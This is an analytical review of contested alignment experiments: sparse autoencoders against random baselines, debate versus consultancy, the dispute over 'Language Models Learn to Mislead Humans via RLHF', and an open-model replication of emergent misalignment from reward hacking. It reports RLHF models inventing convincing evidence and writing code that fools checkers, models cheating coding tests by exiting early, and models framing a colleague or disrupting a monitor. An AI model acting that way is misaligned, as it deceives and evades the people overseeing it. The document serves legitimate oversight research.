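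The revised paper has some evidence for the complaint. The team ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features, and measured the average similarity between true features and their closest latents. Increasing the number of active latents from 20 to 100 improved all four designs, raising TopK's score from 0.64 to 0.83. But the other three scored at most 0.50 even with 100 active latents, so sparsity doesn't explain why they do worse than TopK.

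SAEs might recover the true features better with other settings. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench with the benchmark's recommended settings, and their average similarity to the true features was between 0.56 and 0.79. Three of those designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, had scored between 0.31 and 0.50 when Korznikov and colleagues used the settings from their own experiment. The two groups calculated the average differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Retraining Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs with the recommended settings would show how much of the gap is real.

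A defender can also say that the SAEs hadn't trained for long enough. Korznikov and colleagues found that after 5% of its training, one JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, while most of its latents still pointed close to their random starting directions. They took this as a sign that SAEs learn to reconstruct activations without finding new directions. But you would also expect this if SAEs learn to reconstruct first and find the features later.

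Liu, in *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found such a delay when testing whether SAEs trained from different seeds learn similar dictionaries, as they should if they are finding real features. In a small transformer trained on arithmetic, the SAEs' reconstruction stopped improving after about 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between their dictionaries kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It levelled off at 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

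On the language model Pythia-410M, dictionaries of every size that Liu tried reached 4.3 to 4.7 times the similarity of random dictionaries with enough training. Random dictionaries have very low similarity in a model with 1,024 dimensions, so by a rough calculation the trained dictionaries still reach only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical dictionaries.

So researchers who stop training when the reconstruction error levels off may be stopping far too early. But more training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* also reports that longer training makes the dictionaries agree more, while agreement about when the latents fire and what they do in the model lags behind. Two SAEs can also agree and both be wrong. If L0 is too low, for example, SAEs trained from different seeds might well learn the same blended features.

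### Random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some of these models were fully trained, some had their original weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. As a further control, they replaced a trained model's input with new random noise at every token.

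A language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents from each SAE, then judged whether marked tokens in texts fitted those descriptions. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. For the smallest model, the trained version scored higher than the random one. Training some of the SAEs on a billion tokens instead of 100 million gave similar results, which is evidence against too little training as an explanation.

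SAE researchers mostly accepted the data but said the labelling pipeline explained part of the result. Many latents in a random model fire on a single token, such as "file". A language model can easily describe such a latent and predict when it will fire, so the latent gets a high score even though it reflects nothing learned in training. Anthropic's first SAE paper had reported in 2023 that a one-layer model with random weights had many single-token latents, and others that nobody could make sense of.

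Heap and colleagues found evidence for this explanation themselves. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts, but in random models it stayed low. An SAE on a trained model therefore finds something different, which the usual score doesn't detect. The paper's first title claimed that SAEs can interpret randomly initialized transformers, while the current one criticizes only the metrics.

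This reply defends the SAEs but weakens some of the evidence for them. If a latent for "file" scores about the same as a latent for an abstract concept, then high scores for trained models are also weak evidence that an SAE has found anything interesting.

Words in ordinary text already form a sparse pattern, and Heap and colleagues suggest that transformers with random weights may preserve or even amplify it. If so, the SAEs may be describing the random model correctly. They cite a study of chess-playing models in which SAEs found much more structure in trained networks than in random ones, and note that useful concepts in chess may not be sparse in the way words are.

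A stricter control would remove the words as well. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies an image model, includes SAEs trained on artificial activations that have the same covariance as the real ones but are otherwise random.

### An audit of the measures

If the measures are unreliable, tying with or beating a random SAE doesn't mean much. Chanin tested six of the measures in SAEBench, the standard benchmark suite for SAEs, partly by using a positive control, an ideal SAE that a sound measure should rank first. This SAE, made for SynthSAEBench, had the correct directions for the 4,096 most common features and identified exactly when each was active.

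One measure, spurious correlation removal, ranked it below 11 of 35 ordinary trained SAEs. This measure removes latents to rid a classifier of a misleading cue. When Chanin removed the 500 latents most associated with the cue, better SAEs tended to score lower, with a rank correlation of −0.64. On a related measure, targeted probe perturbation, SAEs scored lower the longer they had trained, at least when many latents were removed. Chanin recommends dropping both measures.

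Korznikov and colleagues didn't use either of them, so these failures don't affect their results. They did use probing, which performed better in the audit. Probing scores generally rose as an SAE's directions became more similar to the true ones, but they stopped being informative near the top. With 16 latents, almost every SAE could detect single features with over 99% accuracy, even though their average similarity to the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Chanin couldn't check causal editing or the description score this way, because both need a model that processes real language.

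For the audit, Chanin also measured noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different seeds. The smallest trustworthy difference between two single scores is about 3.9 times their standard deviation. For probing with one latent, this was 0.035. The gap between Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAE and their frozen decoder on that test was 0.029, so comparing a single run of each could easily miss it. For probing with five latents, the smallest trustworthy difference was 0.012 and the gap was 0.052. The more precise five-latent test therefore does separate a trained SAE from a random one, but the first abstract included only the noisier one-latent result.

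Noise is a bigger problem for people who want to improve SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design with three seeds each. On many of the measures, including probing with one latent, a different variant came out best with each seed, so two researchers who each ran the comparison once would probably have chosen different winners. The most reliable measure was a version of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 tasks, but even that separated similar SAEs poorly.

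### Reading the two controls together

If an SAE does badly on a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests, how to interpret the result depends on how the same kind of SAE, trained the same way, did on the two controls.

| Recovers known features? | Clearly beats random versions on real data? | What the practical failure implies |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The run was probably sound, so the failure counts against using the method for this task |
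| Yes | No | The method can work, but either it learned little from the real data or the measure can't detect what it learned |
| No | Yes | Training found something useful, but perhaps not the features that people wanted, so the design or settings may be at fault |
| No | No | The failure says little about the idea, and earlier high scores on the same measure are weak evidence for it |

TopK belongs in the second row based on the test with equal frequencies, and somewhere between the second and fourth based on the realistic test. BatchTopK and JumpReLU clearly failed to recover the known features, but they are harder to place because whether they beat the random versions depends on the measure and the baseline.

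The second row is the hardest to interpret because either the SAE or the measure could be at fault. One way to find out would be to train the frozen baselines on the artificial data too. A TopK SAE with a frozen decoder can't recover the 3,200 features, because its decoder directions are random. If it still came close to the fully trained TopK SAE at probing, the measure would be at fault, and the near tie on Gemma 2 2B would no longer be evidence against TopK.

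### From artificial activations to real ones

Even an SAE that recovers every known feature may fail on a real model. Korznikov and colleagues built their artificial activations by adding up features with fixed directions that occur independently, which is close to the assumptions behind SAEs. They also gave each SAE exactly as many latents as there were features. In a real model, related concepts tend to occur together, some concepts may not correspond to a single direction, and nobody knows how many there are. Changing only how often each feature occurred cut TopK's recovery from 99.9% to 43%.

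Korznikov and colleagues argue that SAEs which fail on a simplified case are unlikely to do better on a realistic one. This is plausible for BatchTopK and JumpReLU, but the simplified case they used is harder than a real model in at least one respect. With 20 features active in only 100 dimensions, random overlaps between features add noise equal to about 45% of each feature's strength. For 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the noise would be about 26%, if real features also pointed in random directions. A design that fails in 100 dimensions might therefore still work in 2,304. Repeating the test with 2,304 dimensions would show whether it does.

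## Debate and RLHF experiments: whether the changed set-up tests the same claim

Disputes over sparse autoencoders are mostly about how researchers trained them or chose their settings, while the dispute over debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems, is about the design of the experiment. Early tests found that debate didn't help. Later tests found that it did, but the researchers had changed what the judge could see. Such a change may correct a fault in the earlier test, or it may replace the original claim with an easier one. There is a similar dispute over a well-known finding about RLHF, but there the critics blame bugs for a positive result rather than a negative one.

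In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two copies of an AI system argue for opposite answers to a question and a less capable judge decides which is right. If lying successfully is harder than refuting a lie, a system trained to win debates should learn to tell the truth. People could then supervise systems that know more than they do.

### Debate with an open book

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, tested a very simple version of debate with people in every role. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Hired writers argued for the correct answer and for a tempting wrong one, using up to 500 characters and one to three short supporting quotations for each. The writers earned a bonus when a judge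 chose their answer, and a bigger one if that answer was wrong.

The judges were 194 crowdworkers, who had 90 seconds per question and could look through the whole story. On the largest group of questions, about half the total, they were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone and 73.3% when they also had the quotations. Adding the arguments lowered this to 71.7%. Accuracy in the three conditions followed the same order on the other questions.

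Parrish and colleagues did not think this was strong evidence against debate. They attributed the result mainly to the two writers having worked independently, so that neither had pointed out the flaws in the other's argument. They also considered the time limit, but pilot tests with limits of 60 and 120 seconds had given almost the same results. Nearly a quarter of the judges who answered a survey said they had come to mistrust the arguments and ignored them.

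The team tested its main explanation later that year, in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). New writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments, and 16 judges, the better half of a pilot group, had up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8% of the time with the story and the quotations, 72.8% with the arguments as well, and 72.2% after also reading the counter-arguments. The drop was not statistically significant. When judges had a stronger incentive to abstain if unsure, they were wrong about equally often with and without arguments.

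Poor writing doesn't seem to have been the problem either, since two raters gave a sample of the arguments an average score above 7 out of 10. Parrish and colleagues had proposed a fix, tried it and reported that it failed. They concluded that debate doesn't help people with this kind of question, though it might help on highly technical tasks.

### Closing the book

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used QuALITY again with a different design. The team included two of Parrish's co-authors. Judges could no longer read the story. They saw only the debaters' arguments and the short passages the debaters quoted, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and continue for as many rounds as they liked, though longer debates slightly lowered their score.

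The new experiment also added a baseline, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert. The researchers assign this consultant an answer to argue for, which is wrong half the time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used the same baseline and also hid the story, but had language models do all the arguing. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent. "No help" means the judge saw only the question and the two answers.

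| Study | Who argued | Who judged | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84 | 74 | not measured |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78 | 80 | not measured |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88 | 78 | 60 |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 76 | 54 | 48 |

The ten-point gain in the first row is only just significant (p = 0.04). The comparison was also imperfect because Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June, and the group of debaters changed over those months.

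With GPT-4 arguing, debate had no advantage over consultancy. GPT-4 kept repeating quotations and was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were more accurate if it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than if it argued for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing and deceiving, and that debate would do better than consultancy as AI systems improved.

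This was a prediction that others could test, even if it could also have been an excuse, and the results of Khan and colleagues soon agreed with it. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and a language model pick the most persuasive one. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Lakatos would have called that progressive, at least for debate in which the judge can't read the story.

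### Which change mattered

Michael and colleagues list three main differences that might explain why they succeeded where Parrish's team failed. In the Michael study, debates could go on for any number of rounds, judges could ask questions, and judges couldn't read the story.

Later results count against the first two explanations. Khan and colleagues found that human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could question the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, cut their debates from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. The hidden story is therefore the most likely cause, although the writers and the judges also differed between the studies.

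One reason Michael and colleagues suggest is that Parrish's judges may have learned more by skimming the story than they could from the arguments, and so paid little attention to them. This fits an experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which every language model used as a judge answered questions about a text better by reading the text itself than by following a debate about it.

The early and late results are therefore compatible, because arguments can help a judge who can't see the evidence while adding little for one who can. Hiding the story is reasonable if the worry is that future AI systems will know things their supervisors can't look up, which is how Michael and colleagues defend it. But it changes the question being tested, so it doesn't fix the earlier experiment.

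Several features of the new design also make the judge's job easier than it might be in practice. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters differed from the judges only in access to information, not in reasoning ability. They write that their results depend on the system that verifies quotations. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell.

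The quotations themselves may account for part of the gain. Parrish's first study separated the effect of the quotations from that of the arguments, but Michael and colleagues had no condition in which judges saw both sides' quotations without any argument. Their consultancy results partly address this. Consultants revealed more of the story than debaters did (5.8% against 3.5%), yet their judges were less accurate, so the amount of quoted text can't explain the difference. But a dishonest consultant chooses only passages that suit the wrong answer. Judges in a debate might do better more because two people with opposite aims chose the passages than because of the rebuttals.

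### When nothing is hidden

A supervisor may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning. Testing debate under those conditions requires questions where the judge sees everything the debaters see but is worse at working out the answer. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran this test along with the older kind, using nine sets of questions and sampling 128 from each. Three sets were about a text that the judge couldn't see. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and college-level science, and had no hidden text.

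Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four language models judged, from the small Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Debate beat consultancy on every set. When the text was hidden from the judge, every judge except Gemma 7B also did better with debate than when answering alone.

Without a hidden text, the benefit mostly disappeared. On the five sets that used only words, the four judges compared with answering alone as follows:

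| Judge | Effect of debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues regard only the two middle rows as informative. Gemini 1.5 Pro was as capable as the debaters, so it didn't need their help, and Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn anything from a debate. Excluding Gemini 1.5 Pro follows from the purpose of debate. Excluding Gemma 7B is harder to justify, because debate is supposed to help weak judges, and the team doesn't seem to have said in advance how weak is too weak. Even with both models excluded, the team describes the benefit as small or absent.

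They offer two replies in defense of debate. One is that judging a debate is unfamiliar to language models, because developers train and select them largely for their ability to answer questions directly, so fine-tuning them to judge debates might help. This fix can be tested, but asking the judge to reason step by step or showing it worked examples had already failed to produce a clear improvement.

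The other reply is that nobody in these experiments trained the debaters to win. Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and their argument that it gives accurate supervision applies only once training has settled on the best strategies. Kenton and colleagues prompted existing models to argue, as Khan and colleagues mostly had. This is a fair objection, but it limits what the encouraging results show as much as the disappointing ones, because a debater trained against the judge might find dishonest tactics that a prompted model never tries.

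Barnes and Christiano reported one such tactic in 2020, from experiments with human debaters mostly on counterintuitive physics problems. The dishonest debater could build a long argument from many small steps. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was wrong, but neither could confidently identify the mistaken step. Michael and colleagues found no serious problem with these obfuscated arguments, but an honest debater can often settle a question about a story with a few quotations, which leaves little opportunity to use the tactic. An experiment with a hidden story may therefore miss the failure that matters most when the gap is in reasoning.

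Researchers were still working on both problems in 2025. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes work by Brown-Cohen and colleagues on when a form of debate stays reliable despite obfuscated arguments, and a study by Engels and colleagues of how the chance of successful oversight changes with the capability gap between the overseer and the system. Deliberately varying this gap is a better answer to the complaint that a judge was too weak or too strong than excluding judges after seeing the results.

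### An adviser with orders to lie

Most of debate's clear wins are over consultancy, so they depend on consultancy being a fair baseline. Kenton and colleagues say it is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A helpful, knowledgeable adviser would be wrong much less often.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a consultant argues for the correct answer on a share q of the questions, the judge's accuracy is

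qa + (1 − q)b

where a is the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the correct answer and b is the accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong one. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest human consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so b was 60%. The overall accuracy was 74%, which makes a about 88% if half the consultants were honest. With those values, a consultant who was right six times out of seven would have brought the judge to 84%, the same as debate. The estimate is rough, since judges might trust a consultant more if they knew that it was usually right, and a consultant's honest mistakes would probably fall on harder questions.

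Consultancy looks even weaker under the scoring rule that Michael and colleagues used. A judge who gave the correct answer a probability of p after choosing to continue t times scored

log₂ p − 0.05t

A judge who stopped immediately and called the answers equally likely would score −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, which is better than that, and −1.24 in consultancies with people, which is worse.

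Kenton and colleagues also tried a stronger baseline, open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it would choose itself. They built it from existing conversations, keeping those in which the consultant's assigned answer matched the one the same model gave when asked directly. The model's own answer was correct on 88% of the questions with a hidden text, 84% of the text-only questions without one, and 71% of those with images. They built open debate in the same way, with one debater defending the model's own answer and the other opposing it.

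Compared with this baseline, debate no longer made judges more accurate. On questions with a hidden text, judges were more accurate with open consultancy. On the other questions, weaker judges also did better with open consultancy, while the best judge was about equally accurate with both.

But average accuracy can be misleading. If an adviser is right 88% of the time, a judge who accepts everything it says is also right 88% of the time and never catches a mistake. Kenton and colleagues found that judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong advice. In open debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often, but also rejected some right ones. If the judge's verdicts were used to train the model, open consultancy would risk reinforcing the model's mistakes.

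Michael and colleagues told the consultant to lie because they designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, for a future in which people can't tell a model's true answers from its false ones. Comparing debate with this kind of consultancy is a fair test of whether debate protects a judge from a deceptive adviser, but a poor guide to whether someone with a question for an ordinary AI system would do better to set up a debate.

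The models in these experiments are long out of date, but recent work still cites the comparison with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites the same three studies for debate's advantage, and includes the condition that the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. It also points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a kind of consultancy, so the baseline resembles normal use in form, though not in how often the adviser lies.

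### RLHF and the art of persuasion

If consultancy is a stand-in for RLHF, the effects of RLHF itself matter too. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, reported that RLHF makes models better at convincing people but no more likely to be right. Khan and Bowman, who had worked on the debate experiments, co-authored the paper. Earlier studies had made models misleading on purpose, for example by prompting them to deceive. Wen and colleagues wanted to show that standard training also produces this behaviour unintentionally.

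The team used two tasks. In one, Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and argued for its choice. The team trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The task-specific reward model was trained on human judgements that Khan and colleagues had collected, and the general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In the other task, a coding model wrote programs and got a reward if they passed two easy tests.

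People then checked outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the story questions, they had three minutes and could read the passage. For the programs, they had ten minutes and could run their own tests. In the table, approval is the share of all outputs that people thought correct. The last two columns cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

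| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training (%) | Wrong outputs approved after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. After training, the models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. They also wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the checkers' own tests.

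As a positive control, Wen and colleagues trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate and, when wrong, misled people much less often. The team took this as a sign that its RLHF code worked. It is evidence against a gross error in the training code, but the control bypassed the reward model, so it couldn't reveal a fault there.

### The cut stories

Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment but ended up disputing it in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, on the ICLR Blogposts site. They ran the original code for the story task with the general reward model and got a similar result, in which the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure.

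They also noticed that the trained model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the published model from before the RLHF stage answered B 88.5% of the time. Answers based on the stories should have been more evenly divided, so they went through the code.

Fluri and colleagues found that the code cut every story off after 482 tokens, although Llama 2 can take about 4,000 and the passages average about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the cut stories with the full ones, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions no longer had a definite answer. GPT-4o could answer over 90% of them from the full story, so it was probably a competent judge. The reward model saw none of the story, only the question, the two answers and the argument.

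The cut alone nearly guaranteed half of the original finding. A model that answered the remaining 12% to 14% of questions perfectly and guessed the rest would be right about 56% or 57% of the time. It might do a little better by using hints in the text or the wording of the answers. The untrained model was already at about 52%, so training could improve it very little. A reward model without access to the story also has no good way to distinguish a true argument from a merely plausible one.

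Fluri and colleagues then changed the set-up. They gave the whole story to both models, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can take much longer texts, and had the model give its reasoning before its answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, instead of staying near 50%, and the reward rose with it. Their appendix reports a rise from 36% to 70%. A starting score of 36% is worse than guessing, which suggests that some early answers were incomplete. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer, but a final score of 70% or more is much too high for guessing.

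### Putting the faults back

A better result after several changes doesn't show which change was responsible. Fluri and colleagues therefore reran their new set-up with the two faults restored, cutting the stories for the main model and hiding them from the reward model.

| Set-up | Access to the story | Accuracy after training | Reward rose while accuracy fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, Llama 2 | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | About 50% | Yes |
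| New set-up, Llama 3.1 | Full for both | 72% | No |
| New set-up, Llama 3.1, faults restored | Cut for the model, hidden from the reward model | Near chance | No |

Comparing the last two rows shows that access to the story made a large difference to accuracy. But if the faults had been enough to cause the reward hacking, it should have returned when they did, and it did not.

Fluri and colleagues nevertheless write in their summary that the reward hacking was "entirely due to" the missing text. Their own experiment contradicts this. The changes of model and prompt remain possible causes, alone or combined with the missing text. So do the settings, because the new model required them to re-tune the learning rate and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Since they changed the model and the tuning as well as fixing the bug, a sceptic could object, as critics do when a new method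 introduces several improvements at once, that the effects of the changes can't be separated.

A test of the old set-up with more of each story is missing. Most of the stories were too long for Llama 2 to take in whole, but it could have taken several times as much text as it got, or Fluri and colleagues could have used only the shorter stories. They say they lacked the computing power for further tests, since each run with the full stories took about three days on eight large graphics processors.

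The run with the faults restored also supports Fluri and colleagues less than it appears to, because they counted reward hacking only if accuracy fell. Wen and colleagues had made the weaker claim that people's approval rises by more than correctness does. In that run, the reward seems to have risen while accuracy stayed near chance. If so, the model may still have learned to sound right without being right. Testing this would have required people to check its answers, and Fluri and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study.

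### What counts as a standard set-up

The original team didn't accept that these were bugs. They replied that popular training libraries commonly cut long texts, and that many companies can't afford longer ones, even if the leading laboratories can. They said they had hidden the story from the reward model on purpose, to represent a person with no time to check a long document, and pointed out that the debate experiments had also hidden the story from the judge. They also argued that whether a set-up is intended to produce misleading behaviour is a matter of degree.

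The comparison with the debate studies has some merit. The task-specific reward model learned from people who hadn't been able to read the story, so hiding the story from the model matched its training data. The result also resembles Khan and colleagues' finding that selecting consultants' most persuasive arguments made judges less accurate. The story task can be seen as consultancy with training added, in which a single adviser learned to get high scores from a judge that couldn't check its claims.

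But unlike the reward model, the judges in the debate studies had verified quotations and either an opposing debater or the chance to ask questions. The argument also fits the general reward model less well, because its training data came from people comparing answers to their own questions. Fluri and colleagues retested this general version. The reward model also differed from the people in the study itself, who could read the passage for three minutes. That is enough time to search for a quotation and find it missing, though not to read a whole story carefully.

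The critics' main answer was that the paper by Wen and colleagues had disclosed neither choice. Its main text does not say that the stories were cut or that the reward model did not see the passage, and it describes the training as a common RLHF pipeline. Disclosure matters more than usual here because the paper's claim was partly that the set-up was ordinary. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues also hid the story, but they said so prominently and discussed how it limited their results, so readers could decide how far to generalize.

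Which claim the experiment can support therefore matters more than whether the cut was a bug or a decision. The story task is reasonable evidence that RLHF can teach a model to mislead people when the model rarely has the information to answer correctly and the reward model can never check the answer. It is weak evidence about what happens when developers give both models the text. Fluri and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in commercial systems that learned from their users' reactions.

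The programming task is less vulnerable to these objections. Fluri and colleagues found that the code cut about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense, unreadable style that misled the checkers. But they did not rerun that experiment, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. Wen and colleagues also described the reward for this task openly. They chose it after a pilot study in which people checked programs with two or three simple tests. The reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63). The share of wrong programs that people approved nevertheless rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, which makes this task the better evidence that RLHF can mislead people without anyone intending it.

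## Replications designed to test the reply itself

Blaming a failed result on poor execution implies that the same test would come out better if run properly. Researchers can check this by running the disputed version and a corrected version side by side. DeepMind did roughly this when it retrained its own SAEs, and Fluri and colleagues did it in reverse when they put two faults back into their corrected RLHF experiment. Each of these was a single case, but psychologists have tested the complaint on ten disputed replications at once, nine of which had failed.

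### Ten replications, each run twice

The Reproducibility Project: Psychology (2015) repeated about a hundred published experiments, and most of the findings did not replicate. In 11 cases, the original authors had objected to the replication's design before data collection, and the replicators had not fully addressed their objections. Only one of those 11 replications succeeded. Gilbert and colleagues, who criticized the project in 2016, thought the unresolved objections probably explained the failures.

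Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020), in *Many Labs 5*, took ten of the 11 and revised each protocol to address the objections. They sent the revised protocols for peer review, by the original authors where they were willing, and changed them again until the journal's editor accepted them. For example, one earlier replication had used online workers, and the revised version used undergraduates at elite universities, as the original study had. In an experiment with small children, the revised version replaced pictures of caterpillars with pictures of frogs.

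The team also reran the old protocols with many more people. This let them test two excuses separately, that the first replications had been badly designed and that they had been too small. Altogether, 13,955 people took part at 59 sites. The table gives effect sizes as correlations, where 0 means no effect.

| Version | Median effect size | Median number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 | 76 |
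| First replications | 0.11 | 85.5 |
| Old protocol, run again | 0.04 | 562.5 |
| Revised protocol | 0.05 | 629.5 |

On average, revising the protocol increased the effect by 0.002 or 0.014, depending on the analysis, and neither increase differed reliably from zero. The original effects were larger than those in the first replications by an average of 0.27, so bad design explained almost none of the gap.

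Two of the ten revised protocols gave statistically significant results, while none of the old ones did. But both effects were at least two-thirds smaller than in the original studies, and the revised protocol did significantly better than the old one in only one of the two cases. In a study of racial attitudes, the revised protocol did significantly worse, with an effect of −0.16 against 0.05 for the old one. Psychologists who bet on the results expected about three successes in ten with either protocol, and their bets barely correlated with which studies succeeded.

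The experiment's main weakness is its lack of a positive control. If an original finding was a false positive, no protocol could have reproduced it, however good the advice. Ebersole and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the old protocols were already careful, so their result is weak evidence about the effect of advice on careless replicators.

### How far this applies to machine learning

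The psychologists' result is a reason not to accept an objection just because an expert made it sincerely and in advance. But such objections are probably right more often in machine learning than in psychology. Many of the revisions in *Many Labs 5* changed who took part or which examples they saw, and these changes made little difference. In machine learning, new settings or a small correction to the code can make a large difference, as they did for Brigato and colleagues' baselines and for ROME.

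Machine-learning researchers can also swap one part of an experiment at a time, whereas psychologists can't bring back the same participants in the same state of mind. If someone uses the original code, data and model and still can't reproduce the result, the new set-up is no longer the most likely explanation.

The experts in *Many Labs 5* got one revised protocol per study, whereas a defender of an alignment method can propose a new learning rate after every failure. A similar experiment in machine learning would have to set the number of repairs in advance. It could take ten failed tests of methods whose inventors had objected, let the inventors revise each set-up once, and run both the original and revised versions. This would give a first estimate of how often such complaints are right, which the famous cases of successful complaints can't provide.

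Tests like this are uncommon in other fields too. The review *Open science interventions to improve reproducibility and replicability of research* listed 69 measures that might help and found no studies of 52 of them.

### Reward hacking outside Anthropic

In alignment, the nearest equivalent is a reproduction that varies the things a defender would blame. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. Researchers call this spread from narrow bad behaviour emergent misalignment. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment exactly because Anthropic had used its own models and training environments.

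In March 2026, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute rebuilt the original experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The coding tasks allowed three cheats, such as ending the program before the tests could fail. In one version, the team described the cheats in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In the other, they first trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the cheats.

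The finding that models learn to cheat replicated well. With the cheats in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most of the three KL penalty strengths the team tried. This penalty discourages a model from moving away from its starting point. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The spread to other behaviour was much less consistent. The table shows how often, in percent, the models that learned to cheat from documents misbehaved on four unrelated tests. The two runs of each model differ only in the random seed.

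| Model and run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Questions about its own goals and values | General questions from earlier research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 65 | 4 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Olmo 7B, second | 39 | 10 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 25 | 9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 15 | 15 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Most of the effect comes from the first test. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned on average than models that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. The evidence for Olmo 7B was weaker because its comparison model had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

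Golechha and colleagues wanted a misaligned model to study, and they tried hard to get one. They moved to harder coding problems, made the models explore more and rewrote the descriptions of the cheats, all of which a defender might have asked for. The remaining explanations they list include model size, the small number of cheats (which a model could memorize) and unknown features of Anthropic's training. Outsiders with enough computing power can test the first two, but only Anthropic can fully test the third.

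A defender of the original finding could also object to the scoring. The team replaced the original judges with one stricter judge and dropped two of the six tests. It had reasons, since the old judges sometimes counted gibberish or a refusal to answer as misaligned, but both changes make it harder to compare the new rates with Anthropic's. The reported averages also seem to count the two dropped tests as zeros. The first Olmo 7B run's average of 12.8% is the sum of its four rates divided by six, and dividing by four would give 19.3%. Comparisons within the reproduction are unaffected because every listed average follows the same pattern.

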